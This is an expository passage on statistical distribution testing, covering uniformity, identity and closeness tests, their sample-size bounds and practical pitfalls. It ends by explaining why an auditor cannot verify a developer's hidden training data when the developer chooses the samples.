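| Error probability if the count is roughly normal | 0.7% | 1.8% |

### Why the first analysis asked for too many samples

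Goldreich and Ron's analysis in 2000 required a number of samples proportional to √k/ε⁴. The extra factor of 1/ε² comes from a shortcut that Goldreich repeats in his lecture notes. The proof drops the −c² from the second term of the variance and replaces t with an upper bound, c^(3/2). For the uniform source in the example, this turns a term that is zero into about 21,000. The bound on the standard deviation rises from 20 to 147, which is more than the gap of 96 between the means.

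In general, the shortcut estimates the noise at about n^(3/2)/k^(3/4), while the signal is about 2ε²n²/k. The signal exceeds this estimate only when n is at least on the order of √k/ε⁴. With the exact variance, the noise for a uniform source is only about n/√(2k), and √k/ε² samples are enough.

For a source that is far from uniform, the second term of the variance can be large, but only when some values are much more likely than 1/k, and those values also produce many extra collisions. Suppose the collision probability is (1 + x)/k, where x is at least 4ε². The signal is then proportional to x, and t − c² is at most 3x/k² + (x/k)^(3/2). The signal therefore exceeds this part of the noise once n is well above both √(k/x) and 1/x, neither of which is more than √k/ε², up to constants. Diakonikolas and colleagues completed this argument in 2016, showing that the field's first uniformity test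 is optimal up to a constant factor.

### No test can do much better

Every test needs on the order of √k samples. The uniform distribution makes all values equally likely, so a tester loses nothing by randomly relabelling the values before looking at them. After that, the only information left is which draws match. Suppose there are a million values and the source uses only 10,000 of them, equally often. Its distance from uniform is 0.99, but 20 draws contain no repeat with probability about 98%, and without a repeat the tester cannot tell this source from a uniform one.

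In *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (2008), Paninski established the dependence on ε by proving that √k/ε² samples are necessary, up to a constant factor. The proof pairs the values and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which value gets probability (1 + 2ε)/k and which gets (1 − 2ε)/k. For ε = 0.25, a tester who knew the results of the tosses would need only a few dozen draws to check whether the more likely values make up three quarters of the draws, or half, as they would under the uniform distribution. Without those results, the tester has to rely on repeated values. Paninski's bound implies that with k = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, no test can keep both error probabilities at 1/3 or less with fewer than 243 draws.

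The true requirement is probably about twice that. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives a formula for the lowest possible sum of the two error probabilities on a large domain. The sum is the probability that a normal variable lands more than u/2 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, where u = 2√2 × nε²/√k is the signal-to-noise ratio in the uniform case. For 2,771 draws, u is 4.9 and the sum is 1.4%. About 490 draws are enough to bring the sum down to 2/3.

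The calculation with 2,771 draws covers only one far distribution, although it is the worst one for this test according to *Sharp Constants in Uniformity Testing via the Huber Statistic* (Gupta and Price, 2022). The published proofs use generous constants and cover every far distribution and every domain size.

| Samples for k = 10,000 and ε = 0.25 | What the number is |
|---|---|
| 243 | Minimum for any test, from Paninski's bound |
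| about 490 | Kipnis's estimate for the best test |
| 2,771 | Chebyshev's inequality, for the uniform source and the hard example |
| 102,400 | Canonne's proof for the collision test, 64√k/ε² |
| 160,000 | Learning the distribution to within ε, k/ε² |
| 332,800 | Canonne's version of the crude analysis, 13√k/ε⁴ |
| 1,280,000 | Diakonikolas and colleagues' proof, with error probability 1/4 |

A tester that learns the distribution first needs 640,000 samples, four times the learning figure, because its estimate must be within ε/2. Taken literally, the 2016 proof requires even more than that, but it is useful for showing how the collision test's requirement grows with the domain. If the domain is 10,000 times larger, the collision test needs 100 times as many samples, while learning needs 10,000 times as many.

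### Other statistics

Several other statistics also need only on the order of √k/ε² draws. Paninski's test counts the values that appear exactly once, which are most numerous when the source is uniform. Canonne found a flaw in the original proof for distributions far from uniform and replaced it with a different argument. Another test computes the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the uniform distribution. With 2,771 draws, this distance averages 0.758 even when the source is uniform. It averages 0.765 in the hard example, and it varies so little between samples that the difference is detectable. When there are fewer draws than values, the distance equals the fraction of values that do not appear.

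| Statistic, with 2,771 draws | Mean if uniform | Mean in the hard example | Standard deviation if uniform | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 384 | 480 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| Values that appear once | 2,101 | 1,975 | 28.8 | 4.4 |
| Values that do not appear | 7,580 | 7,653 | 15.6 | 4.7 |

The collision count has the best ratio here. Gupta and Price proved that, over a wide range of sample sizes, no statistic that adds up a score for each value's count has a better ratio in the limit. The collision test also accepts slightly non-uniform sources, up to a distance of ε/(2√k) from uniform, or 0.00125 in the example. Its weakness is that one unusually frequent value can dominate the count. For example, a value that appears 20 times contributes 190 collisions.

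Counting the values that appear once avoids this problem, since replacing one draw changes the count by at most two. That helps when a few draws may be corrupted. It also helps when the tester must add random noise to the result to protect the privacy of the people in the data, because the count needs less noise. The test stops working when the sample is much larger than the domain and every value appears many times.

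The distance to uniform is similarly stable and works for samples of any size. It also has the best proven guarantee when the error probability δ must be tiny, because the sample size it needs grows with √log(1/δ) for large domains, while the collision test's can grow with log(1/δ). At ordinary error rates, however, the collision test did better in Gupta and Price's simulations. With 10,000 values, 10,000 draws and ε = 1/8, it erred 1.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the distance test. With 100,000 values, 100,000 draws and ε = 1/10, it erred about 1 time in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the distance test. Gupta and Price then designed a statistic that combines the advantages of both. It squares the difference between each value's count and the expected count when the difference is small, as the collision test in effect does, but grows only linearly when the difference is large.

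Pearson's χ² statistic squares the difference between each value's count and its expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. For a uniform reference and a fixed number of draws, it is equivalent to counting collisions. Theorists often let the number of draws follow a Poisson distribution, because this makes the counts of different values independent and simplifies the proofs. The number of collisions then varies with the sample size, which adds noise. Subtracting each value's count from its squared difference removes this noise. The corrected statistic's main advantage is that it also works for non-uniform references, with the expected counts changed to match.

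### Reducing any known reference to the uniform case

A test for uniformity can also check whether a source matches any other known distribution. For example, suppose the known distribution gives "yes", "no" and "unsure" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The tester makes five labels for "yes", three for "no" and two for "unsure", then replaces each reply from the source with one of that reply's labels, chosen uniformly at random. If the source matches the known distribution, each of the ten labels has probability 0.1, so the tester only has to check whether the labels are uniform.

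If the source instead answers "yes", "no" and "unsure" with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, each "yes" label has probability 0.06, each "no" label about 0.133 and each "unsure" label 0.15. Half the sum of the absolute differences from 0.1 is 0.2, the same as the distance between the original distributions. Splitting a value into equally likely labels divides the difference in its probability equally among them, so the total does not change.

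This works directly when every reference probability is a multiple of 1/m for some reasonably small m. Goldreich added two steps to handle other reference distributions, which Canonne presents with the following numbers.

1. The tester replaces each draw, with probability 1/2, by a value chosen uniformly at random. This halves all distances and ensures that every value has probability at least 1/(2k) under the altered reference.
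2. The tester rounds each altered reference probability down to a multiple of 1/(4k) by sometimes replacing the value with a new, extra value. For instance, if a value has probability 2.7/(4k), the tester keeps it with probability 2/2.7, or 74%. This at most halves the distances again.
3. The tester splits the values into 4k equally likely labels and runs a uniformity test with distance ε/4.

The tester can do all this without knowing the source's probabilities, because every step depends only on the reference. The number of samples is proportional to √k/ε², so quadrupling the domain size k and dividing the distance ε by four multiplies the number of samples by 2 × 16 = 32. Better choices in the first two steps reduce this factor to about 12.2. The corrected χ² statistic avoids the splitting and may need fewer samples in practice.

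The uniform distribution is therefore the hardest reference on k values to test against, up to a constant factor. Some references are much easier. If a reference gives nearly all its probability to ten values, the number of samples needed depends mainly on those ten values rather than on the size of the domain.

### Large and continuous domains

Although √k is far smaller than k, it is still enormous for data with many features. For strings of d bits, it is 2^(d/2). A black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, so the test needs around 10¹⁵⁴ samples.

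On a continuous domain, draws from a distribution with a density never repeat. The tester can divide the range into bins and count repeats within each bin, but will miss any difference that cancels out inside every bin. However narrow the bins are, some density oscillates fast enough for this to happen. Canonne credits Lucien Le Cam with the 1973 proof that no test works for arbitrary densities in total variation distance.

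Kipnis gives an example from weather-style forecasting, where a model assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. If the predictions are right, the position of the actual outcome within the predicted distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is uniformly distributed. Suppose the density of these positions instead rises and falls by 20% in 50 regular waves, which puts it at distance 0.064 from uniform. With 50 equal bins, each bin contains exactly one wave, so the binned data are uniform. With 303 bins, the binned data keep about 96% of the distance. By Kipnis's formula, 303 is also the largest number of bins with which a test on 5,000 outcomes can detect a difference of this size with error probabilities that add up to 10%, because more bins would leave too few outcomes in each.

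If the density is smooth, meaning it cannot change faster than some fixed rate, the tester can use bins of width proportional to ε and lose only a small part of the distance. There are then about 1/ε bins, and substituting k = 1/ε into √k/ε² gives 1/ε^(5/2) samples. For ε = 0.1, that is about 316 samples, ignoring constants. The statistician Yuri Ingster proved that this rate is the best possible.

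### Assumptions about structure

Bit strings have no smoothness to rely on, but other assumptions can help. A distribution on d-bit strings is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never makes a string less likely. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Rocco Servedio showed that about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to test whether a monotone distribution is uniform. This number follows from the signal-and-noise rule. If a monotone distribution is ε-far from uniform, its strings have more 1s than 0s on average, by an amount at least proportional to ε. In a uniformly random string, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √d, so its average over n strings has a standard deviation of √(d/n). The signal exceeds the noise when n is larger than about d/ε².

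*Testing Unate Distributions* (Lee, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a weaker assumption, in which each bit pushes the probability consistently up or consistently down but the tester does not know which. Every distribution with independent bits satisfies it. Counting 1s no longer works, because bits that favour 1 can cancel out bits that favour 0. Learning the direction of every bit first can take about d² samples. The paper's test instead guesses each direction only slightly better than chance, and the paper shows that the errors for different bits are nearly uncorrelated. The test then adds up the evidence from all the bits, using about d^(3/2)/ε² samples, and the paper proves that no test can do much better. For 100 bits, ignoring ε, constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed falls from about 10¹⁵ to roughly 100 under the stronger assumption and 1,000 under the weaker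 one.

Bun and colleagues built uniformity tests for distributions with two other kinds of structure. If a decision tree with s leaves describes the probabilities, the test uses d raised to a power proportional to log(s/ε) samples and steps. If a quadratic polynomial describes them, the power is roughly 1/ε⁹. The number of samples and steps is then polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but at ε = 0.25 the power is around 262,000, ignoring constants.

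The tester has to know that the distribution is monotone from something other than the samples. Checking whether an arbitrary distribution on bit strings is monotone takes exponentially many ordinary samples, just as testing for uniformity does. If the distribution isn't monotone, the test can accept it even when it is very far from uniform. For example, the test can be fooled by a source that chooses at random between a string of all 0s and a string of all 1s, because it produces as many 1s as 0s on average.

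### Conditional samples

A tester with more control over the source can work without such assumptions. In the subcube conditional model, the tester fixes the values of some bits and receives a random string that matches them. If it fixes all the bits but one, the remaining bit is a coin toss whose bias the tester can measure directly, without waiting for a long string to repeat.

With this kind of access, about √d queries are enough to test whether any distribution on d bits is uniform, or around ten queries for 100 bits, again ignoring ε, constants and logarithmic factors. Conditional samples can also be used to check assumptions about a distribution's structure. Lee and colleagues use about d^(3/2)/ε² queries to test whether each bit has a consistent direction, and each query fixes all but one bit.

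A polling company can obtain conditional samples by interviewing only people who fit a description. Someone with a fixed file of records can only search it for matches, and will usually find none when the description specifies 99 of 100 features.

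## Testing whether two unknown distributions are the same

An auditor comparing a server with a trusted copy of a language model cannot list the probability of every possible reply, so the trusted copy does not count as a known reference. The auditor needs a closeness test, which uses samples from both.

The tests against a known reference cannot be applied directly when both distributions are unknown. Extra collisions in the uniformity test are evidence that the source is not uniform, but here they may only mean that both distributions are concentrated on the same few values. The tester also cannot split common values into equally likely labels, because it does not know which values are common until they have appeared several times in the samples.

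### Comparing counts value by value

Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, take about n draws from each source and count how often each value appears. If a value appears X times in the first sample and Y times in the second, it contributes one term to the test statistic

Z = Σ ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y),

where the sum covers every value that appears at least once. The tester accepts if Z is at most a constant C times √n. Here are two small cases with three values.

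| Counts | First value | Second value | Third value | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = (3, 0, 1), Y = (1, 2, 1) | (4 − 4)/4 = 0 | (4 − 2)/2 = 1 | (0 − 2)/2 = −1 | 0 |
| X = (4, 0, 1), Y = (0, 3, 1) | (16 − 4)/4 = 3 | (9 − 3)/3 = 2 | (0 − 2)/2 = −1 | 4 |

The two samples in the second case contain five and four draws. Their sizes can differ because the analysis lets each size follow a Poisson distribution with mean n.

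The tester subtracts X + Y so that a value with the same probability under both sources contributes zero on average. Suppose such a value appears j times in total. Each appearance is equally likely to have come from either source, so X behaves like the number of heads in j fair coin tosses and Y like the number of tails. X − Y then has mean zero and variance j, so (X − Y)² averages j. Subtracting X + Y, which equals j, leaves an average of zero. This is true whatever the value's probability, so the tester doesn't need that probability as an input.

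Coin tosses also give exact probabilities for small samples. In the second case, the values appear 4, 3 and 2 times in total. If the sources were identical, Z would reach 4 only if all four appearances of the first value fell in one sample and all three of the second fell in one sample, whether the same one or the other. This has probability 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, or about 3%.

A value that appears only once contributes (1 − 1)/1 = 0, so all the evidence comes from repeated values, as it does in the uniformity test. Dividing by X + Y keeps a few common values from producing most of the random variation in Z. Without the division, Z would estimate n² times the sum of squared differences in probability.

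### How many draws the test needs

If a value has probabilities p and q under the two sources and appears j times in total, its term averages (j − 1)((p − q)/(p + q))². Chan and colleagues average this over j, add up the values and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When the total variation distance between the sources is ε, the result is

mean of Z ≥ 2n²ε²/(2k + n).

The paper measures distance by the sum of absolute differences (ℓ1 distance), which is twice the total variation distance, so its ε of 0.2 is 0.1 here. The conversion changes the sample sizes only by a constant factor, which can be as large as 4.

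The variance of Z is at most

2 min(k, n) + 5n Σ (p − q)²/(p + q).

If the sources are identical, the second part is zero and the standard deviation is at most √(2n). By Chebyshev's inequality, setting C = √6 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 1/3. If the sources differ, the second part is at most 10n, so when n is below k it changes only the constant. In larger samples, a value can add much to this part only if it also adds much to the mean.

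The number of draws follows from the usual rule that the signal must exceed the noise.

- When n is smaller than k, the mean is at least 2n²ε²/(3k) and the noise is on the order of √n. The mean is larger once n^(3/2) exceeds a constant times k/ε², which gives n proportional to k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).
- When n is at least k, the mean is at least 2nε²/3 and the noise for identical sources is at most √(2k). This gives n proportional to √k/ε².

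The test needs a constant times max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²) draws from each source. The two expressions are equal when ε = k^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 values, and the first is larger when ε is greater. The printed algorithm uses a threshold of C√n for every sample size. But the proof compares the mean with the square root of the smaller of n and k, so a tester with more draws than values should use C√k.

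These bounds are loose. With a million values, ε = 0.1 and 200,000 draws from each source, they put the mean of Z at 364 or more and its standard deviation at 632 or less. Suppose one source is uniform, and the other makes half the values 20% more likely and the rest 20% less likely. Z then averages about 703. For two identical uniform sources, its mean is zero and its standard deviation is about 254, so the two means are about 2.8 of those standard deviations apart.

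### Common values hide the rare ones

No test can do better by more than a constant factor. The √k/ε² part follows from Paninski's bound, because telling the tester that one source is uniform can only make closeness testing easier. The k^(2/3) part comes from a pair of distributions that Batu and colleagues proposed in 2000.

With a million possible values, both sources in the pair give the same 10,000 common values a probability of 1/20,000 each, which accounts for half of all draws. Each source spreads the other half over 250,000 rare values with probability 1/500,000 each, and the two sources have no rare values in common. Their total variation distance is 1/2.

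A tester who knew the first distribution would need only about ten draws from the second. Each draw has a 1/2 chance of being a value the first distribution never produces, so the chance of seeing no such value in ten draws is 1/1,024.

Without that knowledge, the tester has to rely on repeats. Repeats within one sample do not help, because each source is a relabelled copy of the other and both produce the same patterns. The tester must instead count matches between the samples, meaning pairs of draws, one from each source, that have the same value. With 2,000 draws from each source, the common values produce 100 matches on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the sources were identical, the rare values would add only 4 more, too few to distinguish from random variation in the common matches. The tester cannot exclude the common values because most of them have not yet appeared.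 With 10,000 draws from each source, which is k^(2/3), the rare values would add 100 matches and the standard deviation would be about 71, so the difference starts to become detectable.

This calculation rules out only one statistic, whereas a lower bound must cover all of them. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010), the longer version of their 2000 paper, acknowledges that the original proof had gaps. *Testing Symmetric Properties of Distributions* (Valiant, 2007) supplied a complete proof. The proof is difficult because a tester may combine counts of many kinds of repeats, such as values that appear twice in one sample and once in the other, and these counts depend on one another. Valiant's "Wishful Thinking Theorem" shows that treating them as independent Gaussian quantities introduces no meaningful error.

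Chan and colleagues later gave the rare values only a fraction ε of the probability, which produces the full bound of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

### Fewer draws and smaller error probabilities

The tester from 2000 had two stages. It first identified the values with probability above roughly (ε/k)^(2/3) and compared their frequencies directly. It then used collisions to compare the remaining values, none of which was likely enough to dominate the collision count. Chan and colleagues calculated that this approach needs about k^(2/3)/ε² draws even with the best possible version of each stage, which is more than their single statistic needs.

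| Method, for k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 | Formula | Draws, constants dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Learning both distributions | k/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Two stages, 2000 | k^(2/3) log k/ε^(8/3) | 64,000,000 |
| Two stages, each improved | k^(2/3)/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Chan and colleagues' statistic | k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) | 215,000 |

Biologists often run thousands of comparisons and need a tiny error probability for each one. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, found the best possible number of draws for any error probability δ, up to a constant:

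k^(2/3) log^(1/3)(1/δ)/ε^(4/3) + (√(k log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε².

If δ is one in a million, log(1/δ) is about 13.8. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote multiplies the whole sample size by a factor of that order, while the first term here grows only by a factor of about 2.4, the cube root of 13.8.

Their test takes two samples from each source, so every value has four counts, X and X′ from the first source and Y and Y′ from the second. It adds up

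|X − Y| + |X′ − Y′| − |X − X′| − |Y − Y′|.

If the sources are identical, all four counts have the same distribution and the sum has mean zero. Changing one draw changes the sum by only a small, fixed amount, so the sum stays close to its mean and very small error probabilities are possible. The hard part is proving that the mean is large when the sources are far apart. Canonne and Sun (2022) found a simpler proof by writing the mean of each term as an integral of squares, which cannot be negative. The 2020 paper also conjectures that Chan and colleagues' statistic is just as good.

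The same paper covers samples of unequal size, which matters when one source is cheaper to sample than the other. Suppose the tester takes N extra draws from the cheaper source, where N is at most k. At a fixed distance and error probability, the number of draws it needs from the expensive source is proportional to k/√N. For a million possible values, ignoring constants, the tester needs 10,000 draws from the expensive source if it takes 10,000 extra draws from the cheaper one. It needs about 3,200 if it takes 100,000 extra draws, and 1,000 if it takes a million, the same number as for a known reference.

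### Allowing for small differences

None of these tests is guaranteed to accept unless the sources are exactly equal, and real sources never are. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give inexact models, imprecise measurements and contaminated data as reasons. Particle physicists have this problem when they look for departures from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* that the theory's predictions come from simulators that rely on approximations, so a test with enough data can reject the predictions without revealing any new physics.

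The most important decision in planning a test is therefore how much difference to tolerate. If the tester must also accept all sources within a smaller distance ε′, such as half of ε, the number of samples needed rises steeply. The sample counts below are for a million possible values and a fixed ε, with constants dropped.

| Task | Growth | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equality with a known reference | √k | 1,000 |
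| Exact equality of two unknown sources | k^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Telling "close" from "far" | k/log k | about 72,000 |

The last figure is the same whether or not the tester knows the reference, and it grows faster as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05, the formula becomes k/(ε² log k), which gives about 7 million draws, compared with 215,000 for exact equality.

Raising the threshold on Z does not solve the problem. Z has mean zero when the two distributions are equal, but at a given distance its mean can vary widely depending on where they differ. With 200,000 draws, the uniform source and its 20% variation are at distance 0.1, and Z averages about 700. A second pair of sources produces only two of the million values, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 in one source and 0.55 and 0.45 in the other. This pair is only 0.05 apart, but Z averages about 1,000, so any threshold high enough to accept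 it also accepts the first pair, which is farther apart.

Canonne and colleagues reduce this effect by also dividing each term by an estimate of the difference in that value's probability, which they compute from separate draws. Their test for two unknown sources needs, up to constants,

max(√k/ε², k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3)) + k × max(ε′/ε², (ε′/ε²)²)

draws, and no test can reduce the second part by more than a factor of log k. The proof of that limit uses sources that are close to uniform and sources that are far from it, chosen so that many of their moments match, which makes their patterns of repeats nearly the same.

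Tolerance requires no extra samples while the second part is smaller than the first. For a million values and ε = 0.1, this allows an ε′ of about 0.002 when both sources are unknown, ignoring constants. The tester does not have to choose ε′ in advance, because the same algorithm achieves the best tolerance that its sample size permits. An auditor who expects honest differences of several percent, well above 0.002, needs more samples.

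The choice of statistic also affects how much deviation from equality a test can tolerate without needing more data. Kania and colleagues study a simplified problem in which the tester observes d unknown numbers, each with Gaussian noise, and must decide whether they are all zero. When distance is the sum of the absolute values of the unknown numbers, a test that sums the squares of the observations and one that sums their absolute values are equally good at testing exact equality, up to constants. But the test with absolute values tolerates deviations about d^(1/4) times as large, which is 10 times when d is 10,000.

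When two sources are neither equal nor far apart, the test may return either verdict, so two auditors with fresh samples may disagree even though both tests meet their guarantees. *Replicable Distribution Testing* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) requires the verdicts to agree with probability at least 1 − ρ for every pair of sources. The auditors share a threshold picked at random from a range, and each takes enough draws to make the statistic vary much less than the width of that range. The threshold then rarely falls between their two results. With a million values, ε = 0.1 and a 10% chance of disagreement, this takes on the order of 1 million draws, about five times as many as the ordinary test.

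### Easier questions and more powerful access

Some domains are too large for any of these tests. For continuous data, *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2025) describes two common remedies: assuming some structure, such as Gaussian data, or measuring only the differences that remain after the line is divided into a limited number of intervals. Bun and colleagues' tests for restricted families of distinguishers also measure only some differences. Their upper bound based on Rademacher complexity also holds when both distributions are unknown, so those tests need at most a constant factor more samples when the reference is known only through samples.

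Another option is to compare a single property. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* asks the tester to accept identical sources and to reject sources whose entropies differ by at least ε. The entropy of a distribution, Σ p log(1/p), measures how unpredictable its draws are. Up to logarithmic factors, the optimal number of draws is

min(k^(3/4)/ε, k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3)) + (log k)²/ε².

This improves on closeness testing only when ε is below k^(−1/4). Below that point, k^(3/4)/ε is the smaller of the first two expressions, while closeness testing needs √k/ε². For a trillion values and ε = 0.0001, that is about 10¹³ draws instead of 10¹⁴.

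However, entropy does not depend on which values are likely. The two sources with different rare values have the same entropy, so an entropy tester may accept them even though they are at distance 1/2. The method is more useful as one step in a larger test. In a Bayesian network, each variable depends directly on only a few others, and comparing the entropies of small groups of variables shows whether two networks have nearly the same structure. The paper uses this comparison to test closeness in total variation distance. For 100 yes/no variables that each depend on at most three others, and ε = 0.1, its test needs about 10⁸ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning both networks would take only about 80,000 samples, but the running time would be exponential in the number of variables.

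Conditional samples reduce the number of draws much further. In the general version, the tester can restrict a draw to any set of values, not only to strings with certain bits fixed. Most algorithms for this setting choose each set after seeing the earlier draws. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026) studies testers that must choose all their sets in advance. It shows that they need log k/ε² draws, up to smaller logarithmic factors, and proves a matching lower bound. The previous best algorithm needed about (log k)¹²/ε². For a million values and a fixed ε, log k is about 14, compared with 10,000 for ordinary samples. A tester that can adapt its sets needs only about log log k draws, which is less than 3, though all these figures omit considerable constant factors.

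For each set, the algorithm picks a probability at random, then includes every value independently with that probability. If the probability is about right, the set may contain one value whose share of the set differs noticeably between the sources. The lower bound shows why the tester has to try many probabilities. In the hard example, both sources use the same hidden group of values, whose size could be any power of two up to k. A set is informative only if it contains a few members of the group. If it contains none or one, both sources give the same replies, and if it contains many, the differences are hard to find. There are about log k possible sizes, so only about one set in log k is at the right scale. Testing against a known uniform reference has the same log k limit, so in this setting an unknown reference makes testing only slightly harder. Kamath discloses that the algorithm and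 analysis came from a collaboration with an AI model, which at first failed to credit earlier work.

### What goes wrong in practice

The coin-toss argument requires independent draws. Suppose a user compares 100 replies from the server that returns each stored reply ten times with 100 fresh replies from an identical model. If the fresh replies all differ from one another and from the stored ones, they add nothing to Z. Each of the ten stored replies adds (100 − 10)/10 = 9, so Z is 90. This exceeds the threshold of √6 × √100, or about 24, so the test wrongly concludes that the two models differ.

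Practitioners often set the threshold by shuffling instead. They pool the two samples, divide the pool at random many times and record the statistic each time. That does not help here, because shuffling splits each group of ten copies roughly in half and produces values of Z near zero. Data recorded over time cause a similar problem, because neighbouring observations tend to be alike. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) covers detecting when a sequence's distribution changes, and shows that a test calibrated by shuffling raises too many false alarms on such data. Shuffling whole blocks of consecutive observations preserves most of the dependence. In simulations for *DOMIC* (2026), another method for detecting changes, blocks of 20 or 50 observations kept the false alarm rate within about 1.5 percentage points of the intended 5%.

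A tester can also invalidate the guarantee by choosing the threshold after seeing the data. In the small example with Z = 4, the p-value, which is the probability that identical sources would produce a result at least that large, is 1/32. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) points out that an analyst who would have rejected at any p-value up to 0.10 has a false alarm rate of 10%, however small the p-value turns out to be. Such an analyst would be wrong to report 1/32, or about 3%, as the test's false alarm rate. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) argues that this mistake is likely wherever a field has several standard thresholds, such as 5% and 1%.

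Chugg and colleagues recommend e-values for analysts who want to set the stakes after seeing the data. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose average is at most 1 if the sources are identical, so in that case it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. When the stakes are set afterward, tests based on e-values limit the expected loss from false alarms instead of the probability of one.

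Acceptance is evidence that the distance between the sources is below ε only if the sample was large enough to detect every difference of size ε. The most common misreading is to treat it as proof that the sources are equal. With 2,000 draws from each of the two sources that have different rare values, a test will accept nearly as often as it would for identical sources, although the distance is 1/2.

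The tests in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) start by assuming that the two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, rather than that they match. They declare the distributions equivalent only if the data contradict this assumption, so a sample that is too small leads to no conclusion instead of false assurance. Drug regulators use the same logic to decide whether a generic medicine works like the original. Liu and Gandy found that a version based on a normal approximation can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. A version that resamples the data controls this error better but detects true equivalence less often.

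The margin in their two-sample test limits the maximum mean discrepancy, not the total variation distance, so the counterfeit list of Gaussian numbers would pass unless the margin were very small.

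## Why a hidden training distribution cannot be tested the same way

Suppose a company has trained a model that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to see first. It tells a regulator that the patients in its training data have a mean age of 47 and a standard deviation of 19 years, close to the national figures. The regulator could compare the two sets of numbers, as the tester did with reply lengths. But the tester had drawn those replies itself, so only chance could move their averages away from the true ones. Here the company chooses which figures to report. If it is honest, it would compute them from every record, so they would have no sampling error. The risk is that it makes up figures to match what the regulator hopes to see, and a standard error does not measure that risk.

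A sample of the records can mislead the regulator if the company chooses it, even though the regulator can compute the statistics from it. Suppose half the patients should be women, but only 20,000 of the company's 100,000 records describe women. If the regulator picked 400 records at random, about 80 would describe women, give or take 8, which would reveal the shortfall. But if the company picks the records, it can choose 200 women and 200 men, all from real records in the training data. Exactly 200 women might look suspicious, since the number in a random sample from balanced data would typically differ from 200 by about 10. To avoid this, the company can toss a coin to decide the sex of each patient it picks.

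Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, study decision-makers who depend on someone else for their samples. They point out that if that person has different aims, the samples may be unrepresentative, and the decision-maker must account for this when choosing a decision rule.

How well such a rule can work depends on what the company can do. If it can only leave records out, its largest balanced sample has 40,000 records, because it has records for only 20,000 women. A regulator who asks for a balanced sample of 60,000 would catch it, while a company with 100,000 balanced records could comply. This stops working if the company can invent, alter or buy records. *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for telling good sources from bad ones when an interested party selects or modifies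 the samples. Even a sample that meets such conditions shows only that the company has the records, and the company may have trained the model on different ones.

### One percent of undeclared data

A developer can defeat every test in the earlier sections just by omitting records from what it declares. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 million records, declares 99% of them and omits the other 100,000. The omitted records might be texts about exploiting software flaws. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives such texts as an example of data that an auditor would want to know about, and also warns that a developer could falsify its report of the data.

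If P is the distribution of the declared records and U that of the undeclared ones, the training data follow 0.99P + 0.01U. When P and U have no values in common, the total variation distance between this mixture and P is 0.01. A regulator who drew 300 records at random from all 10 million, and who could recognise an undeclared record on sight, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the company draws the audit sample only from the declared records, so the regulator has no chance of finding an undeclared one, however large the sample.

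The classical tests do no better. The sample's mean and standard deviation converge to those of P, and its collisions occur at the rate expected for P. If the regulator compares the sample with a reference sample from P, the closeness statistic Z averages zero. At every sample size, each test therefore accepts a dishonest company with the same probability as an honest one. The tests' guarantees still hold, but only for P, the distribution that supplied the draws. A larger sample makes the regulator more confident about P, which is not the distribution the company trained on.

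Asking the company to prove that each record in the sample was used in training would not help the regulator, since all of them were. Picking record numbers at random from the company's list would not help either, because the company wrote the list and it has only 9.9 million entries.

A difference of 1% is difficult to detect even with honest access. A tester with ε = 0.05 is allowed to accept it. An identity test with ε just below 0.01 on 10,000 possible values needs about a million draws, ignoring constants. For the search, 300 draws are enough only because the regulator knows what to look for.

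### The impossibility argument

No test can solve this problem if the company controls everything the regulator sees. In cryptography, the party that makes a claim is called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier. The prover knows more than the verifier but is not trusted. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover follows the agreed procedure. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does. As with testers, a probability of 2/3 can count as high.

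Suppose the claim is that half of the patients in the training distribution are women. In world A, this is true. In world B, 20% of the patients are women, so the training distribution is at least 0.3 away from any distribution that satisfies the claim.

1. The verifier decides on the basis of its own random choices and the prover's messages.
2. The true distribution can affect these only through the prover, who knows it and may or may not let it influence the messages.
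3. A cheating prover in world B can run the program that an honest prover would run in world A. Whenever the program needs a training record, the cheating prover supplies one from a balanced distribution of its own making.
4. The messages, including the answers to any follow-up questions, therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, so the verifier accepts with the same probability in both.
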